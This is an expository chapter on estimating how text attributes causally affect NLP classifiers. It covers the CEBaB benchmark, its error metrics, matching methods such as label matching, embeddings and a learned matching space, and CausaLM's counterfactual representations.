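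The training set comes in two versions. The "inclusive" version contains all 11,728 training texts, and the "exclusive" version contains one text from each group, 1,755 in all. A classifier trained on the inclusive version would see both the lobster review and its rewrite, a four-star text and a two-star text that differ only in the verdict on the food. It could learn the effect of food from such pairs without being misled by the service. Developers rarely have training data like this, so such a classifier would be a poor test of how well a method copes with learned correlations. Abraham and colleagues therefore trained the classifiers they wanted to explain on the exclusive set. BERT performed only slightly worse with this smaller set. Its macro-F1, a score between 0 and 1 that gives each star rating equal weight, was 0.70 on the test set, compared with 0.73 after inclusive training.

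### Scoring an explanation method

For an edit pair in which *x′* is the version of *x* with the aspect changed to *c′*, the measured individual effect is the difference between the classifier's outputs:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ICaCE}}_f(x, x') = f(x') - f(x)$$

The hat marks an estimate. The true individual effect averages over every review the diner might have written, and this formula uses one. An explanation method *M* sees the text *x* and the requested change and returns its own estimate, *M*(*x*, *c′*). Its estimation error is the average distance between the two over the set *D* of edit pairs:

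$$\text{ICaCE-Error}(M) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,x')\in D} \mathrm{Dist}\big(\widehat{\mathrm{ICaCE}}_f(x, x'),\; M(x, c')\big)$$

Both effects are vectors containing one change for each star rating, and Abraham and colleagues report three distances between them. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance between the two vectors, the cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, and the norm difference is the difference between their lengths.

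Suppose a classifier has three labels, "bad", "average" and "good". It gives a review the probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and after an editor turns the food verdict negative it gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The measured effect is (0.4, 0, −0.4), which has length 0.57. Four possible estimates would score as follows:

| Estimate | Cosine | Norm difference | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0, −0.2), the right direction at half the size | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
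| (0.4, −0.4, 0), the right size, but "average" loses instead of "good" | 0.5 | 0 | 0.57 |
| (−0.4, 0, 0.4), the exact reverse | 2 | 0 | 1.13 |
| (0, 0, 0), no effect | undefined | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The cosine distance ignores size, so the estimate that is half the correct size gets a perfect score. The norm difference ignores direction, so an estimate that has the effect backwards can also get a perfect score. L2 depends on both, but it is 0.57 both for the estimate of no effect and for the estimate with the right size and a partly wrong direction. A method can therefore keep its L2 error moderate by always predicting small effects. For BERT, TCAV, a method that looks for directions in the classifier's representation, had an L2 error of 0.82, almost the same as the 0.81 of label matching, but its cosine distance was 1.00, the same as random guessing.

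Abraham and colleagues trained each classifier five times from different random starting points. Effects are measured separately for each of the five resulting models, so the estimates for a model are compared with its own measured effects.

### The effects in the classifier

Comparing a classifier's predictions within each edit pair also shows how strongly it responds to each aspect, without an explanation method. Here Abraham and colleagues use the classifier's most probable star rating as its output, so the effects are in stars. The table gives the average effect of changing an aspect from negative to positive on the fine-tuned BERT classifier's ratings and on human ratings of the same kinds of edits.

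| Aspect | BERT | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.90 | 1.84 |
| Service | 1.42 | 0.98 |
| Ambiance | 1.27 | 0.93 |
| Noise | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Abraham and colleagues describe the two sets of effects as well aligned. The order is the same in both columns, and the sizes are similar for food and noise, but BERT responds about 45% more strongly than the raters to service and about 37% more strongly to ambiance. BERT's effects varied little between the five training runs, with standard deviations of 0.04 stars or less, so the gaps don't come from one unusual run. The classifier may have learned to give extra weight to service and ambiance because they accompanied high ratings in its 1,755 training texts, just as the classifier in the earlier example learned a service weight of 0.4 instead of 0.2. Abraham and colleagues did not test this explanation.

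When the columns agree, the classifier has learned to use an aspect about as much as people do on average. It may still treat individual reviews differently than people would, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the average. When the columns disagree, the difference reflects how the classifier behaves, so an auditor could reasonably report that this model overweights service.

An inconsistency in the human effects weakens the comparison. Changing the food verdict from negative to unmentioned adds 1.37 stars, and changing it from unmentioned to positive adds 1.02, for a total of 2.39, but changing it directly from negative to positive adds only 1.84. For any one review with one version per verdict, the two steps must sum exactly to the direct change, so the three averages must come from different mixtures of reviews. BERT's two steps, 1.00 and 0.82, sum to nearly its direct change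 of 1.90. The human averages also pool all the splits, including the contested reviews in the training set. Some of the gap between BERT and the raters may therefore come from differences in the reviews.

The size of an effect also depends on the scale of the outcome. On the five-star scale, the effect of food on human ratings is about two and a half times that of noise (1.84 versus 0.72). When Abraham and colleagues reduced the ratings to positive or negative, the effect of food was nearly ten times that of noise (0.77 versus 0.08). A change in noise often moves a rating by a star but seldom changes it from negative to positive.

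### Human edits as ground truth

The editor was never at the restaurant, and the edit is one of many texts that would have met the goal. To see how much this matters, Abraham and colleagues compared 176 pairs of edits in which two editors had received the same review and the same goal. Most pairs differed by at most one star in majority rating, and by less in average rating. The researchers conclude that editing is noisy but that the noise has no major effect on the final score.

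This is reassuring for average effects, where the noise largely cancels, but less so for individual ones, because one star is as large as the average effect of changing the service from negative to positive. The test also used human ratings, and a classifier may react more strongly than people to differences in wording. Because of the noise, even a perfect method cannot reach an error of zero. In the invented lobster example from the first section, the true individual effect was −1.7 stars, and the three possible reviews gave −1.7, −1.9 and −1.5. A method that always returned the correct −1.7 would be off by 0.13 stars on average when scored against a randomly chosen one of them. This minimum error applies to every method, so it distorts the absolute scores more than the comparison between methods.

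Many edits also change a large part of the review. Abraham and colleagues counted the character changes between each original and its edit and divided by the length of the longer text. The results cluster around 0.28 and 0.77. A large edit can be appropriate, because a review that is mostly about the food loses most of its text when an editor removes the food. In one pair of edits, the version with a negative food verdict complains about disgusting food and foul bread, and the version with no food verdict consists only of "Every request was honored and very friendly staff". But an editor who replaces more text is more likely to change something else too. In another pair, an editor replaced "this is a HOTEL restaurant" with "this is an extremely loud restaurant", which added a complaint about noise but also removed the remark about the hotel. The rating fell from three stars to one.

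The labels do not always reflect such changes. One pair of ambiance edits is "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" Three of five workers labelled ambiance as negative in the first, and three of five labelled it as unmentioned in the second. According to these labels, the edit removes a complaint about ambiance, which adds 0.91 stars on average. But the rating went from one star to five, because the edit reversed the diner's opinion of the whole visit. A method that correctly estimated the effect of removing a complaint about ambiance would score poorly on this pair.

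The labels are also coarse. In one review, an editor changed "The food was average" to "The food was above average", and the rating rose from two stars to three. In another, an editor changed the description of the pasta from "flavorless and rubbery" to "amazing", and the rating rose from one to three. Both edits are labeled as a change from negative to positive. An explanation method that works from the labels must give the same estimate for both, while the measured effects depend on how much more positive each edit made the text.

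Toker and colleagues argue more broadly that a benchmark of human edits measures how well a method mimics human editing, not causal effects, because people and language models both approach the task by changing as few words as possible. As evidence, they point out that language-model rewrites beat matching on CEBaB but lose to it on data that Toker and colleagues simulated. The results of Gat and colleagues give this argument some support, since their most accurate rewriter was a small model trained on CEBaB's human edits.

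The criticism is overstated, because the score compares the classifier's outputs, not the wording. A rewrite that shares no words with the human edit gets a perfect score if the classifier responds to both in the same way. Training on human edits may also just teach a model to change one aspect without changing the others. And CEBaB and the simulated data differ in length, subject and causal structure as well as in who wrote the counterfactuals, so we can't conclude that human editing caused the reversal. The remaining concern is that human and machine editors may share a bias. If both tend to leave the review's tone unchanged when a real diner served a bad lobster would have written something angrier throughout, their edits will give similar estimates, and both will understate the effect.

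CEBaB measures direct effects because its editors held the other aspects constant. These equal the total effects only if Abraham and colleagues are right that no aspect influences another. The direct effect does answer the question of how a classifier responds to what a review says about food. But the benchmark cannot show whether a method could handle mediating attributes, since its causal graph has none.

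CEBaB is also limited by its narrow scope. Toker and colleagues describe its reviews as short and simple, whereas their own simulated texts average more than 300 words. In the dataset's documentation, Abraham and colleagues call it "highly limited" for real-world tasks and say they made no effort to cover restaurants, cuisines or regions evenly. They endorse only two uses, research on sentiment analysis and the assessment of explanation methods. The original reviews are skewed towards unhappy diners, with 1,207 of the 2,299 at two stars, so the average effects describe an unusual population of reviews. Abraham and colleagues argue that an easy test can still be informative when methods fail it, and most of the methods they tried could not beat simple label matching. But while a method that fails on one-paragraph restaurant reviews is unlikely to do better on medical records, one that succeeds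 may still fail there.

### Later uses of the dataset

*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) uses the human edits for training as well as testing, drawing 19,684 pairs from them to train a stand-in model that predicts the classifier's output on the counterfactual. *MCCE* (2024) uses the benchmark to test a method designed for cases where some attributes are unlabeled. *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* (2024) measures effects in a linear classifier, a much simpler model than BERT, and finds that these are also close to those measured with the human edits.

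Other papers use CEBaB without its counterfactuals. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) uses it as an ordinary classification task with five star ratings. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) uses only the observational training texts and replaces the star rating with the most common verdict among a review's labels. Results from such papers are not evidence of how well a method estimates effects.

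Gat and colleagues built a second benchmark on the same pattern, with GPT-4 in place of the human editors. They wanted to check their conclusions beyond restaurant reviews, and hand-editing another dataset would have been expensive. They used the stance-labelled tweets from their experiment with planted correlations and set aside 500 for testing. GPT-4 then rewrote most of the tweets in every set in the voices of invented writers. For each test tweet, it also wrote six counterfactuals, each changing the writer's age, gender or job to one of its two other values.

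The published example shows how hard it is to change one such attribute alone. GPT-4 had rewritten a tweet in the voice of a teenage girl, beginning "OMG, like, I totally need feminism". When asked to make the writer a farmer, it placed her in the fields, but it also replaced "OMG, like" with "Gosh" and "my stepmom" with "ma". The age label is still "teen", although the edit removed much of what made the writer sound like a teenager. The difference between a classifier's predictions on the two tweets would therefore mix the effect of the job with the effect of the apparent age. Gat and colleagues report no human validation of the kind that produced CEBaB's 99% figure.

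The stance data include a harder test for matching, because the real texts available for comparison are always about a different subject from the test tweet. ChatGPT's rewrites again had lower errors than matching, averaging 0.39 against 0.59 for the best matching method. But GPT-4 wrote the reference texts, and ChatGPT is an earlier model from the same company, so similarities in their writing may favour the rewrites. Gat and colleagues acknowledge that the references are model-generated. This result supports rewriting less strongly than the same result on CEBaB, where people wrote the references.

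The stance data also show that the choice of distance metric can change which classifier looks easier to explain. One of the two classifiers responds only weakly to the writer's profile. ChatGPT's rewrites had a lower L2 error for this classifier than for the one that responds strongly (0.22 against 0.36), but a higher cosine distance (0.74 against 0.65). When the true effects are small, an estimate can be close to them in absolute terms and still point in a very different direction.

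## Matching each text with a real text that differs in the attribute

Matching applies the idea behind back-door adjustment to one text at a time instead of to groups of texts. For the lobster review, an auditor looks for another diner's review that is similar in every relevant respect except that the waiter was good, and uses it in place of the missing counterfactual. This requires no newly written text and nothing from the classifier except its outputs.

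### The procedure

Suppose the auditor wants the effect of changing the service verdict in "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" from bad to good.

1. Gather the candidates: all the real reviews in some collection whose service label is "positive".
2. Measure how similar each candidate is to the lobster review, and rank the candidates.
3. Run the classifier on the most similar one.
4. Subtract the classifier's score for the lobster review.

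If the best match is "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service" and the classifier gives it 4.7 stars, the estimated effect is 4.7 − 3.8 = +0.9 stars. In symbols, let φ turn a text into a vector, let *s* measure the similarity of two vectors, and let *D*(*c′*) be the set of candidates. Then

$$m(x) = \underset{x' \in D(c')}{\arg\max}\; s\big(\phi(x), \phi(x')\big), \qquad \widehat{\mathrm{ICaCE}}_f = f(m(x)) - f(x)$$

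The usual choice for *s* is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

To estimate an average effect, Gat and colleagues match in both directions. A bad-service review gets a good-service match, a good-service review gets a bad-service match, and a review that doesn't mention service gets one of each. An auditor who matched only the bad-service reviews would estimate the average effect for those reviews, which may differ from the average for all reviews.

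Without the similarity ranking, a candidate picked at random can give an estimate that is wrong on average. In the earlier example of 1,000 reviews, good food adds 0.5 to the score, good service adds 0.2, and the good-service reviews average 0.8. A review that praises the food but not the service scores 0.7, so a random match gives an average estimate of 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1. A review that criticises both scores 0.2, so its average estimate is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The true effect of better service is 0.2 for both reviews.

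### Matching on attribute labels

Label matching, or Approx, requires the match to have the same labels as the original on every attribute except the one being studied. The lobster review praises the food and the ambiance and doesn't mention noise, so its match must do the same and also praise the service. The pizza review qualifies. If several reviews qualify, Abraham and colleagues choose one at random. In the 1,000 reviews, label matching gives the correct estimate of 0.2 in both cases.

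The method holds the labelled attributes fixed and lets everything else vary, including length, tone, price and the strength of each opinion, so a review that calls the soup "decent" can be matched with one that calls the lobster "excellent".

A new text has no attribute labels, so the auditor has to predict them, usually with a small classifier for each attribute. If each of three predicted labels is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time. Suppose that 10% of the matches for a good-food, bad-service review actually criticise the food. Those matches score 0.4 instead of 0.9, so the average match scores 0.85 and the estimated effect of service falls from 0.2 to 0.15. An error on the original review changes the estimate more. If the classifier wrongly labels its food as bad, the auditor will match it with a review that scores 0.4 and conclude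 that better service lowers the score by 0.3.

ConVecs, which Toker and colleagues proposed in 2026, reduces the effect of uncertain labels. It joins the predicted probabilities for all the attributes into one vector and ranks candidates by cosine similarity. If a predictor gives a 55% probability that a review praises the decor and a 45% probability that it doesn't mention the decor, label matching treats the review as praising the decor. ConVecs ranks candidates with similar probabilities higher. The matched texts can still differ in anything the attribute predictors don't capture, and ConVecs can't correct a prediction that is confident but wrong.

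### Fitting a regression to the labels

The auditor can fit a simple model to the classifier's scores instead of looking for a match. For the S-Learner, Abraham and colleagues train a logistic regression to predict the classifier's output from the labels of the four aspects alone. They then run the regression on the lobster review's labels, first as they are and then with service changed to positive, and take the difference between the two predictions.

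The S-Learner's regression smooths out differences in wording that label matching leaves in. Suppose the classifier usually gives 0.7 to reviews with good food and bad service and 0.9 to reviews with good food and good service, but scores terse reviews 0.1 lower in both cases. For a terse review with good food and bad service, the true effect of changing the service to good is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Label matching compares the review's 0.6 with a typical match's 0.9 and returns 0.3, while the S-Learner subtracts the usual scores, 0.9 − 0.7, and returns 0.2.

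The disadvantage of the S-Learner is that it gives any two reviews with the same labels the same estimate, and the form of its regression limits which effects it can represent. If good food adds 0.6 when the service is good and 0.3 when it is bad, a linear regression without an interaction term gives 0.45 for both groups of the 1,000 reviews. A logistic regression allows effects to shrink near the ends of the scale, but it can't fit an arbitrary interaction unless the auditor adds a term for it. The S-Learner also returns an estimate for combinations of labels that never occur. Label matching would find no match for these, which would alert the auditor to the lack of overlap.

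On CEBaB, only label matching, the S-Learner and one other method reached the best score on at least one distance measure. Label matching and the S-Learner had an advantage over most competitors because they used the predicted labels of every aspect and information about which change the benchmark was testing.

### Why propensity scores do badly on text

Statisticians often match units that have similar propensity scores. Two patients who were equally likely to get a drug make a fair comparison on average, even if one is old and the other has asthma.

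*Adjusting for Confounding with Text Matching* (Roberts, Stewart and Nielsen, 2020) explains why propensity score matching is awkward for documents. The paper compares Chinese social media users whose posts were censored with users who wrote similar posts that were not. A post about a protest and a pornographic post can have the same probability of censorship, so a propensity score may pair them. Such mismatches can balance out across a large sample, but an auditor who wants the effect for one text has only that text's match, and a classifier's score for a pornographic post can't be used to estimate its score for a post about a protest.

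To audit a classifier, Gat and colleagues compute the propensity score with a model that reads the whole review, so the scores tend towards 0 or 1, as Gui and Veitch warned. The model might give the lobster review a 1% probability of praising the service and most of the candidates 99%. The closest candidate is then the one with the lowest probability, perhaps a review that mentions the staff so vaguely that the model gives it 60%. Matching this way favours candidates whose service verdict is unclear or mislabelled, and it ignores the food. This may be why propensity matching did worse than random matching on CEBaB, although Gat and colleagues did not test that explanation.

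In *CausalSent Interpretable Sentiment Classification with RieszNet*, Frees and Pollack (2025) note that extreme propensity scores also cause problems for methods that weight texts by the inverse of the score, because they make the weights unstable. They instead train a neural network to produce the weights directly, without first estimating propensity scores. In their film reviews, the word "love" goes with an 18.4% higher chance of a positive review, but they estimate that the word itself adds only 2.9%. The true effect is unknown, so the gap between the two numbers can't confirm the method. The method also estimates only an average effect and provides no matched texts for an auditor to read.

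Roberts and colleagues keep the information in the propensity score but also require matched documents to cover similar topics. They fit a topic model, which describes each document as a mixture of topics, and use it to calculate each topic's share of the document and a score for how strongly the document's words predict the treatment. Documents match if they are close on both. By default, each topic's share only has to be on the same side of 0.1 in both documents, but this becomes hard to satisfy when there are many topics. They tested the method on the text of 3,201 international relations articles to study whether articles receive fewer citations when women write them. The result was similar to that of an earlier analysis in which research assistants coded the articles by hand.

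### Matching on embeddings

An embedding is a language model's representation of a whole text, usually the average of the vectors of its words. Gat and colleagues tried two general-purpose models, RoBERTa and a Sentence Transformer trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. The auditor needs labels only for the studied attribute, to gather the candidates.

Matching on embeddings holds approximately fixed whatever the language model encodes most strongly, such as subject, vocabulary and general tone, but it may not hold a particular attribute fixed. For example, a review that praises a lobster and one that criticizes it may have similar embeddings because both are about lobster. Embeddings can also reflect a review's verdict on the service, so the good-service candidate closest to the lobster review may praise the staff only faintly. An auditor who used that candidate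 would underestimate the effect.

The choice of embedding strongly affects which texts are matched. In *Matching with Text Data*, Mozer, Miratrix and colleagues (2018) paired Fox News articles with CNN articles using 130 combinations of a text representation and a distance measure. Thirteen combinations found no pairs, and the others found between 41 and 1,605 each. Of the 30,647 different pairs, 77% were each found by only one combination. When matched documents should be nearly the same, Mozer and colleagues recommend a representation that keeps as much of the text as possible, since documents with similar topic shares may have only the topic in common.

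Both teams recommend reading the matched pairs. Mozer and colleagues had people rate the similarity of 505 pairs of articles from 0 to 10, with about nine ratings per pair. An auditor can do the same on a small scale, and will soon notice if short complaints are matched with long, unrelated anecdotes. But a reader may overlook a difference in spelling or length that affects the classifier, so pairs that look similar can still give a poor estimate.

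Gat and colleagues matched reviews using a Sentence Transformer trained to predict the star rating. On CEBaB, with one match per review, this did no better on average than random matching. The cause may be that such a model gives similar vectors to reviews that deserve similar ratings, while a review and its counterfactual usually deserve different ones. For a four-star review with a rude waiter, the model will favour good-service candidates that also deserve about four stars, so the estimated effect will be close to zero.

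The published errors fit this account. For the three classifiers that Gat and colleagues trained on CEBaB, the embeddings had a lower L2 error than random matching but a higher cosine distance, at 0.78 to 0.84 compared with 0.62 to 0.64. Estimates that are too small and point in unreliable directions would produce this pattern. This drawback doesn't always make the embeddings less accurate than other matching methods, since Toker and colleagues found embeddings of this type to be the most accurate matching method on their simulated texts.

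### A learned matching space

Gat and colleagues trained an embedding model specifically for matching, with a separate version for each attribute. For each training review, they assembled four sets of texts. Their own illustration uses the lobster review and a change of the service verdict to positive:

| Set | Example |
|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter. |
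| Valid matches | A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service. |
| Misspecified counterfactuals | Excellent lobster and rude waiter. |
| Misspecified matches | Too expensive for a loud chaos with bland food. |

The counterfactuals are rewrites by ChatGPT that change only the service. A misspecified counterfactual is a rewrite that changes the wrong attribute, here by deleting the praise for the decor. (Gat and colleagues label the service in this example as positive, although the waiter is still rude, so either the label or the text is wrong.) Valid matches are real reviews that have the same labels as the original on the other attributes, while misspecified matches are real reviews whose other labels differ.

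The training adjusts the model so that the lobster review's vector moves towards some of these texts and away from others. It does this with a contrastive loss, a penalty that is small when a text *x* is closer to the texts in a preferred set *X*₊ than to those in another set *X*₋:

$$\mathcal{L}(x, X_+, X_-) = -\log \frac{\sum_{x_+} e^{s(x,x_+)/\tau}}{\sum_{x_+} e^{s(x,x_+)/\tau} + \sum_{x_-} e^{s(x,x_-)/\tau}}$$

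Here *s*(*x*, *x*₊) is the cosine similarity of the two texts' vectors. The constant τ, which Gat and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how sharply the loss reacts to small differences in similarity. With one text in each set and similarities of 0.9 to the preferred text and 0.8 to the other, the loss is 0.31. Swapping the two similarities raises it to 1.31. If the preferred text stays at 0.9 and the other drops to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.02.

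The total loss has one term for each of the six pairs that the four sets form, and each term trains the model to place the better set closer to the original text. Together, the terms train the model to rank counterfactuals closest, followed by valid matches, misspecified counterfactuals, and misspecified matches.

The learned space should differ most from a general embedding in the middle of this ranking. "Excellent lobster and rude waiter" consists entirely of words from the original review, while the pizza review shares only the word "and" with it, so most similarity measures would put the first one closer. The training instead moves the pizza review closer, because it matches the original on food, ambiance and noise. Gat and colleagues rank misspecified counterfactuals above misspecified matches because a rewrite at least keeps the original's style and syntax.

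Gat and colleagues need ChatGPT only during training. They also use attribute predictors to discard any supposed counterfactual in which another attribute has changed. After training, they explain a new review by computing its vector and finding the nearest real candidates.

### Results on CEBaB

In 2023, Gat and colleagues compared these methods on five classifiers, all now old. They trained DistilBERT, BERT and RoBERTa on CEBaB's original reviews, and they prompted the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 without training them. The candidates came from half of the exclusive training set, which has 1,463 reviews in their version. The table gives the estimation error, averaged over the five classifiers and the three distance measures.

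| How the match is chosen | One match | Ten matches |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity score | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| At random | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Embeddings trained to predict the rating | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| General embeddings (either model) | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Identical labels | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Learned matching space | 0.52 | 0.46 |

The learned space had the lowest average error in both columns, but it beat label matching by only 0.06 with one match and 0.03 with ten. General embeddings did almost as well as label matching and needed no labels for the other attributes.

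It is less clear which part of the training produced the improvement. Gat and colleagues retrained the model, leaving out each of the four sets in turn, and the L2 error stayed between 0.65 and 0.67 when the candidate matches were ordinary reviews. Training without any machine-written texts gave 0.66, and replacing the human attribute labels with ChatGPT's predictions gave 0.65, the same as the full method. An auditor with a collection of ordinary reviews could therefore probably train a useful matching model without language-model rewrites or human labels.

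The full ranking reduced error when Gat and colleagues added edited texts to the candidates. When these were machine rewrites that had changed the wrong attribute, the full method had an L2 error of 0.70, compared with 0.81 for a version trained without valid matches and 0.83 for one trained without misspecified counterfactuals. Those two versions had learned to prefer any text that closely resembled the original. When the added texts were CEBaB's human-written counterfactuals, the full method usually found the right text, so its average error over the three distance measures fell to 0.09. An auditor won't have such texts, but the test confirms that the quality of the candidates limits the method more than the ranking does.

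### Averaging several matches

Every method in the table improved when Gat and colleagues replaced the single best match with the average of the ten best. The classifier's score for a match differs from its score for the true counterfactual partly by chance, because a different diner wrote the match with different wording. If these chance errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.4 stars, averaging ten matches reduces the standard deviation to about 0.13. If the matches also share an error of 0.1 stars, which averaging can't remove, the typical total error falls from 0.41 with one match to 0.16 with ten.

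Part of the gain from averaging matches comes from the noise in CEBaB's reference, which is a single human rewrite. If the matches were as good as rewrites by a second editor, with scores that vary as much as those of the human rewrites, the difference between one match and the human rewrite would have twice the variance of a single rewrite's score. Averaging ten matches would reduce this to 1.1 times, which lowers the typical error by about 26%. The reductions in the table are between 12% and 20%. Averaging ten random matches even gave a lower error than a single match with identical labels, 0.54 against 0.58.

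Adding more matches eventually increases the error, because the later ones resemble the original less. When Gat and colleagues used the learned space to find matches for the DistilBERT classifier, the error fell until they averaged about 20 matches, then rose, and after about 100 it was as high as with a single match. The error changed less with the number of matches for less accurate rankings, since their twentieth match was hardly worse than their first. With random matching, an average over all the candidates is the mean score of the texts with the other attribute value, so subtracting the original's score gives an estimate that is confounded in the same way as the difference in means.

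Finding more matches per review takes almost no extra time. With the learned space, Gat and colleagues took 0.27 seconds to find matches for 100 reviews, whether they retrieved one match or 100 per review and whether they searched 250 or 1,000 candidates. Asking ChatGPT for one rewrite of each review took 245 seconds, about 900 times as long. A small rewriting model took 84 seconds. Label matching took 1.95 seconds because it has to run three attribute predictors on each review. These times exclude training the matching model, which includes paying for ChatGPT's rewrites. But the auditor trains the model only once and can then use the same matches to explain any number of classifiers.

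### When no good match exists

Each of CEBaB's four aspects has three possible labels, so the three aspects on which a match must agree with the original have 27 possible combinations of labels. Some combinations will be missing from a collection of several hundred reviews, and label matching then finds no match. In such cases, Toker and colleagues accept a candidate with one wrong label. In the 1,000 reviews, if the wrong label is the food verdict, this would add an error of 0.5 to an effect of 0.2.

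Ranking texts by similarity always produces a best match, even if it is a poor one. Mozer and colleagues avoid this by setting a caliper, a maximum distance beyond which two documents don't count as a match. For most of their methods, they set it so that only the closest 0.1% of all possible pairs qualified. A stricter caliper gives better matches, but for fewer documents. Depending on the method, between 2% and 87% of the Fox News articles had a match.

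Leaving out texts without a match changes the population over which the effect is averaged, as Roberts and colleagues point out. Suppose good service adds 0.1 to the score of reviews that praise the food and 0.4 to the score of those that criticise it, and the two groups are equally common. If the collection contains no reviews with bad food and good service, the auditor can match only the first group and will report 0.1 instead of the true average effect of 0.25. The auditor should then describe which reviews the estimate covers.

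### Candidates from another domain

Collections of labelled text often cover a different subject from the texts under audit, as with the stance-labelled tweets of Gat and colleagues. No matching method could hold a tweet's subject fixed in that case, although a stance classifier is likely to respond to the subject.

The methods' errors were therefore closer together. Averaged over one and ten matches, the error was 0.66 for random matching, 0.62 for general embeddings and 0.59 for the learned space. (The paper's printed average for label matching is 0.66, but its separate entries average 0.62.) The learned space reduced the error of random matching by about 11%, compared with 18% on CEBaB, averaged the same way. The two benchmarks also differ in their classifiers and attributes, so the change of subject may not explain the whole gap.

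### Differences that nobody labelled

Matching on labels doesn't control for length, style and other unlabelled features. Gat and colleagues argue that this does not bias an average effect in a large sample, provided these features are unrelated to the attributes, but it does affect the estimate for an individual text. Suppose a classifier subtracts 0.3 stars from long reviews, and half of all reviews are long, whatever their verdict on the service. The lobster review is short, and half of its possible matches are long, so its estimated effect will be 0.15 stars too low on average. Averaging over more matches doesn't remove this error. Long reviews have the opposite error, so the errors cancel over the whole population.

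Differences in length between the originals and their matches may not cancel in a small sample, because the reviews under audit may happen to be shorter than the candidates. If satisfied diners write shorter reviews, the differences won't cancel however large the sample is. Matches that resemble the original in style would reduce both problems, which is one reason Gat and colleagues include counterfactual rewrites in training. A rewrite keeps most of the original's length and phrasing, so the model learns to treat those features as part of the similarity. With ordinary reviews as candidates, however, removing the rewrites from training raised the L2 error only from 0.65 to 0.67. A collection of a few hundred reviews may rarely contain one that has the same labels as the original and also shares its style.

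## Changing the representation instead of the text

A collection of real reviews may contain no good match for the lobster review. Another way to estimate the effect is to leave the text alone and change the representation that the classifier's encoder computes from it. If the new representation kept everything about the lobster review except the verdict on the food, the change in the prediction would measure how much that verdict had contributed.

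Feder and colleagues proposed this in 2021, when language models could rarely write a convincing counterfactual text. They named their method CausaLM.

### Training an encoder to forget an attribute

CausaLM works in four steps:

1. Copy the pre-trained encoder from which the classifier under study was built.
2. Train the copy further on the same kind of text, so that it loses the studied attribute and keeps the attributes that might confound it.
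3. Train a new classifier for the original task on top of the altered encoder.
4. Run both classifiers on every test text and compare their outputs.

The second step uses this loss function, averaged over *n* training texts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathcal{L}^i_{\mathrm{mlm}} + \mathcal{L}^i_{\mathrm{nsp}} + \mathcal{L}^i_{\mathrm{cc}} - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}^i_{\mathrm{tc}}\Big)$$

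The first two terms are the errors on BERT's original training tasks, guessing hidden words and judging whether one sentence follows another. Lowering them preserves the encoder's general ability to represent language. The cc term is the error in predicting a control attribute, which might confound the estimate, so lowering it keeps that attribute in the representation. The tc term is the error in predicting the studied attribute. It has a minus sign, so training raises this error, and λ sets the term's weight.

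CausaLM uses gradient reversal to remove information about the studied attribute from the representation. A small network, called a head, learns to predict the attribute from the representation. A layer between the encoder and the head passes the representation up unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ on its way back down. Each update therefore improves the head while changing the encoder to raise the head's error. The encoder can raise that error only by removing the information that the head uses. A minus sign on the head's loss would not be enough without this layer, because training could then raise the error by making the head predict wrongly while the representation stayed the same.

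The heads' tasks depend on the attribute being removed. When removing gender, Feder and colleagues train one head to predict the gender of the person in the sentence and the control head to predict the person's race. When removing adjectives, they hide every adjective and an equal number of other words, and one head predicts which of the hidden words were adjectives. The control head labels the remaining words as nouns, verbs and so on.

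The estimate, which they call TReATE (textual representation-based average treatment effect), is the average distance between the two classifiers' outputs over the test texts *I*:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{TReATE}} = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I}\big\lVert f_{\mathrm{CF}}(x_i) - f_{\mathrm{O}}(x_i)\big\rVert_1$$

Here *f*<sub>O</sub> is the classifier on the original encoder, and *f*<sub>CF</sub> is the classifier on the altered encoder. The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute changes in the label probabilities, which is between 0 and 2 for each text.

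### Experiments with planted correlations

To test the method, Feder and colleagues needed texts for which they could produce counterfactuals. For adjectives, they deleted every adjective from reviews, so that "It's a lovely table" became "It's a table". For gender and race, they generated the Enriched Equity Evaluation Corpus (EEEC), 33,738 sentences from 42 templates. Each sentence describes a person's mood or a situation that suggests one, and the classifier predicts the mood. Replacing "Sara" with "Dan" and "she" with "he" changes the gender, and replacing "Sara" with "Nia" changes the race that the name suggests.

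Feder and colleagues made three versions of each dataset, called balanced, gentle and aggressive, in which the studied attribute has a weak, moderate and strong correlation with the label, respectively. The correlations are 0.005, 0.069 and 0.242 for race, and 0.056, 0.4 and 0.76 for adjectives. For adjectives, they produced the gentle version by deleting the half of the negative reviews with the highest share of adjectives, and the aggressive version by also deleting the half of the positive reviews with the lowest share.

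The table compares the true effect with three estimates. The INLP column uses a method, described below, that removes an attribute from the representation without retraining the encoder. Feder and colleagues did not run INLP for adjectives.

| Attribute | Version | True effect | CausaLM | Difference in means | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | balanced | 0.397 | 0.385 | 0.01 | – |
| Adjectives | gentle | 0.376 | 0.351 | 0.094 | – |
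| Adjectives | aggressive | 0.634 | 0.603 | 0.126 | – |
| Gender | balanced | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.02 | 0.313 |
| Gender | gentle | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.076 | 0.331 |
| Gender | aggressive | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.057 | 0.437 |
| Race | balanced | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.08 | 0.591 |
| Race | gentle | 0.027 | 0.04 | 0.044 | 0.621 |
| Race | aggressive | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.19 | 0.650 |

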